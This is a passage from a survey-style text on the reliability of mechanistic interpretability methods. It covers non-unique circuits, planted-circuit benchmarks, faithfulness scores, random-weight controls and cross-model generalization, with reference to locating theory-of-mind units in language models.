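Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR. The network was small enough to test every *circuit*, meaning every selection of neurons and the connections between them. They found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical operations.

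The problem remained when the researchers started from an algorithm. They took two candidate algorithms, searched for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention, and found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm. All of these matches describe the same network with the same weights, so passing every intervention cannot show which of them is right.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that began with algorithms. The number fell when one network had to learn several logical operations at once, which suggests that more demanding behaviour leaves fewer valid explanations. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a circuit can pass by getting four cases right. Stories about beliefs vary in many more ways, so researchers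 can exclude more explanations by testing cases in which rival algorithms predict different answers.

The same problem occurs in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. They varied how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits from the models.

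Circuits for rare and common words differed in their connections, but this may not mean that they use separate mechanisms. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits preserved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with new words of the same frequency also produced different circuits, so part of the variation came from the search itself.

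To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised word after another. They confirmed by ablation that the two tasks used different components. In these models, the two circuits differed in function as well as structure.

This affects how to interpret disagreements between theory-of-mind localizers. Tsvilodub and colleagues used a simple rule and a strict rule to select units for latent beliefs, and the two sets shared only half their units. The units selected by just one rule may still have the same function. To find out, researchers would have to test each set on the stories used to select the other.

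### Scores on planted circuits

Researchers can measure how often a search finds the right components only in a network whose circuit they already know. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 such small transformers, 85 of which come from short computer programs. A compiler turns each program into a transformer, and a second transformer learns to perform the same steps with more natural weights. Training continues until interventions on the known circuit always have the predicted effect and interventions elsewhere leave the output unchanged.

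*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) extended this collection and compared seven methods on 16 of the networks. Each method scores or selects connections between components. The table gives medians across these networks. For the two middle columns, each method could select at most as many connections as the true circuit has.

| Method | How it works | Selected connections that are right (%) | True connections found (%) | Ranking score |
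|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter | 71 | 56 | 0.979 |
| EAP | Estimates each effect from gradients | 60 | 59 | 0.960 |
| EAP-IG | Averages gradients over several intermediate states | 58 | 58 | 0.975 |
| Graph circuit learning | Learns from other networks with known circuits | 53 | 46 | 0.945 |
| PGExplainer | Trains a small network to score connections | 50 | 49 | 0.887 |
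| Subnetwork probing, connections | Trains a mask over connections | 50 | 47 | 0.855 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | Trains a mask over whole components | 50 | 36 | 0.848 |

The ranking score, known as AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one. When the circuit is small, a method can score high and still rank many false connections above true ones. In a network with 262 connections, of which 15 belong to the circuit, a score of 0.95 means that an average of about 12 false connections rank above each true one. Tan and colleagues used a different configuration to calculate the score for graph circuit learning.

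A method can also preserve a model's behaviour better without finding more of its circuit. Both kinds of subnetwork probing preserved behaviour better than graph circuit learning did, but one found about the same share of the planted connections as graph circuit learning and the other found a smaller share. A study that checks only behaviour could therefore accept a circuit that is missing much of the real one.

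This comparison includes none of the theory-of-mind localizers, so its scores don't measure their error rates. EAP is the closest match because Han and colleagues used a similar gradient estimate for neurons. Researchers could test the belief–photograph contrast in the same way by planting a program in a model that tracks who saw an object move. But real language models are much larger, and their circuits may be less tidy.

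For real models, a benchmark has to measure *faithfulness* because nobody knows the true circuit. If $m$ is the log odds of the right answer, the faithfulness of a circuit is

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}.$$

A circuit's faithfulness is calculated from the log odds for the whole model, the circuit and a baseline. In the baseline, every component has the value it would have for an alternative prompt with a different answer. For the circuit, only the components outside it have those values. If the log odds are 3 for the whole model, −3 for the baseline and 2.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is (2.4 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.9.

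*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark that compares methods this way. The follow-up competition, reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), measured how far faithfulness was from 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so lower scores are better. On Llama-3.1-8B, one version of EAP-IG scored 0.01 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and 0.22 on hard school science questions. Random selection scored 0.74 on both. The benchmark has no questions about beliefs, and the results for simple sentences may be weak evidence of how the methods perform on long stories.

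The result also depends on how researchers switch off the rest of the model. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit for finding circuits, changing the values that replace the switched-off activations can reverse the ranking of methods.

Another test uses a network in which there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which standard brain-imaging analysis appeared to find responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. The paper reports a similar demonstration in which a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Many of its activation patterns correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but not necessarily the probe's success.

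A random network can still carry information because different words produce different activations. It would probably respond differently to "photograph" and "believes", so a localizer would find selective units in it too. Researchers should therefore compare the trained model with both chance and a random version of the model. A trained model that fails the task is another useful comparison, and Han and colleagues used GPT-2 this way.

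### How far a finding travels

A result can be correct for one model but provide little evidence about others. Two models have no units in common, so researchers must first decide what counts as finding the same thing in both. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes five ways components of different models can correspond. The examples in the table are invented.

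| Correspondence | Example for false beliefs |
|---|---|
| Function | Both models have heads that retrieve what a character saw. |
| Development | These heads appear after a similar amount of training. |
| Position | They are about halfway through the layers. |
| Relations | They use information from heads that mark who was present. |
| Configuration | Their weights have a similar geometric structure. |

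Trott tested two of these correspondences with heads that attend to the previous token. He used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per size, each with a different random seed. The heads appeared at about the same time in nearly every run, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training. They developed somewhat earlier and more strongly in larger models. Their position varied more, both between seeds and between sizes.

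These heads do something simple that helps with almost any text. Belief tracking is more complex, so there is less reason to expect different models to develop it in the same way. Prakash and colleagues found an order-label mechanism that serves the same function in both the Llama and Qwen model families. None of the theory-of-mind localization studies described here compares models that differ only in random seed, which would be the simplest test of whether a result is an accident of one training run.

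In each of six models, Han and colleagues ranked pairs of tasks by how many important neurons the tasks shared. The rankings were similar from model to model (an average correlation of 0.70), as were the effects of removing neurons (0.59). These figures cover all 46 tasks, only one of which was about beliefs, so they mainly show that broad domains such as language and arithmetic separate in similar ways across models.

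Even within one model, changes in wording can change the results. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that different templates for sentences like the one about Mary and John produced systematically different circuits. In work on beliefs, the probes of Bortoletto and colleagues became less accurate when ten random tokens were added, and the subspaces that Prakash and colleagues found in restaurant stories differed from those in BigToM.

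Localization is also harder in models that reason at length before answering. The experiments described so far mostly studied short answers given without such reasoning. A reasoning model may first write that Nadia did not see the move and still thinks the keys are in the drawer. At the last token, it then only has to copy "drawer" from its own text, so a localizer applied there may find the components that do the copying. The model inferred Nadia's belief earlier, at a token position that differs between responses.

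*Reasoning Theater* (2026) illustrates this difficulty with exam questions. In DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, linear probes on single tokens of the reasoning predicted the final answer barely better than chance, but probes that combined information from many tokens succeeded.

Ablation is also harder to interpret in a long response. Suppose switching off some units gives the model a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each token. This would hardly affect a one-word answer, but over 1,000 tokens the chance of at least one error would be 63%. Control units would need testing on responses of similar length.

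*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models generally did no better on theory of mind than comparable non-reasoning models, and that limiting the length of their reasoning improved their results. Removing the multiple-choice options greatly improved the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 reasoning model on one benchmark. A localization study that used the multiple-choice format might therefore find components that handle the options.

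### Checking an imagined 1%

Suppose researchers claim that 1% of a model's units hold theory of mind. They used belief and photograph stories to select 1,311 of its 131,072 units. Switching these off lowered accuracy on false-belief tasks from 85% to 60%, while switching off random units from the same layers lowered it to 80%. The table gives invented results for further checks and shows how they could change the claim.

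| Check | Invented result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Run the localizer on the same model with random weights. | On new stories, the selected units distinguish beliefs from photographs half as strongly as in the trained model. | Wording may explain much of the selectivity. |
| Run it on small transformers with a planted belief-tracking circuit. | 60% of the selected units belong to the circuit. | If the error rate is similar in the real model, about 500 of the 1,311 units are mistakes. |
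| Repeat the selection with five new sets of stories. | 700 units appear in at least three selections. | These 700 are a better set to test. |
| Replace activations with values from other stories instead of zeros. | Accuracy falls to 74%, compared with 82% for random units. | Much of the original drop came from using zeros. |
| Exclude the 1,311 units and select another 1%. | Switching off the new set lowers accuracy almost as much. | The first set is not the only one that matters. |
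| Keep only the 1,311 units and give all others their values from a story in which Nadia watches Tom. | The model answers "pocket". | The selected units cannot preserve her belief on their own. |
| Train the best possible edit for the selected units and for random ones. | Both edits improve the answers equally. | Successful steering is not evidence of location. |
| Test a simpler operation, such as remembering two places. | Switching off the selected units also impairs this. | The units may serve memory for places. |
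| Repeat the study with new wording, random seeds and model families. | The localizer finds units that matter in four of six models. | The finding travels to some models, although the list of units does not. |

These results would still support the claim that the selected units contribute to false-belief answers in this model. They would not show that the units "hold" theory of mind, because the belief is lost when the rest of the model changes, and the units may only help the model remember where things are.
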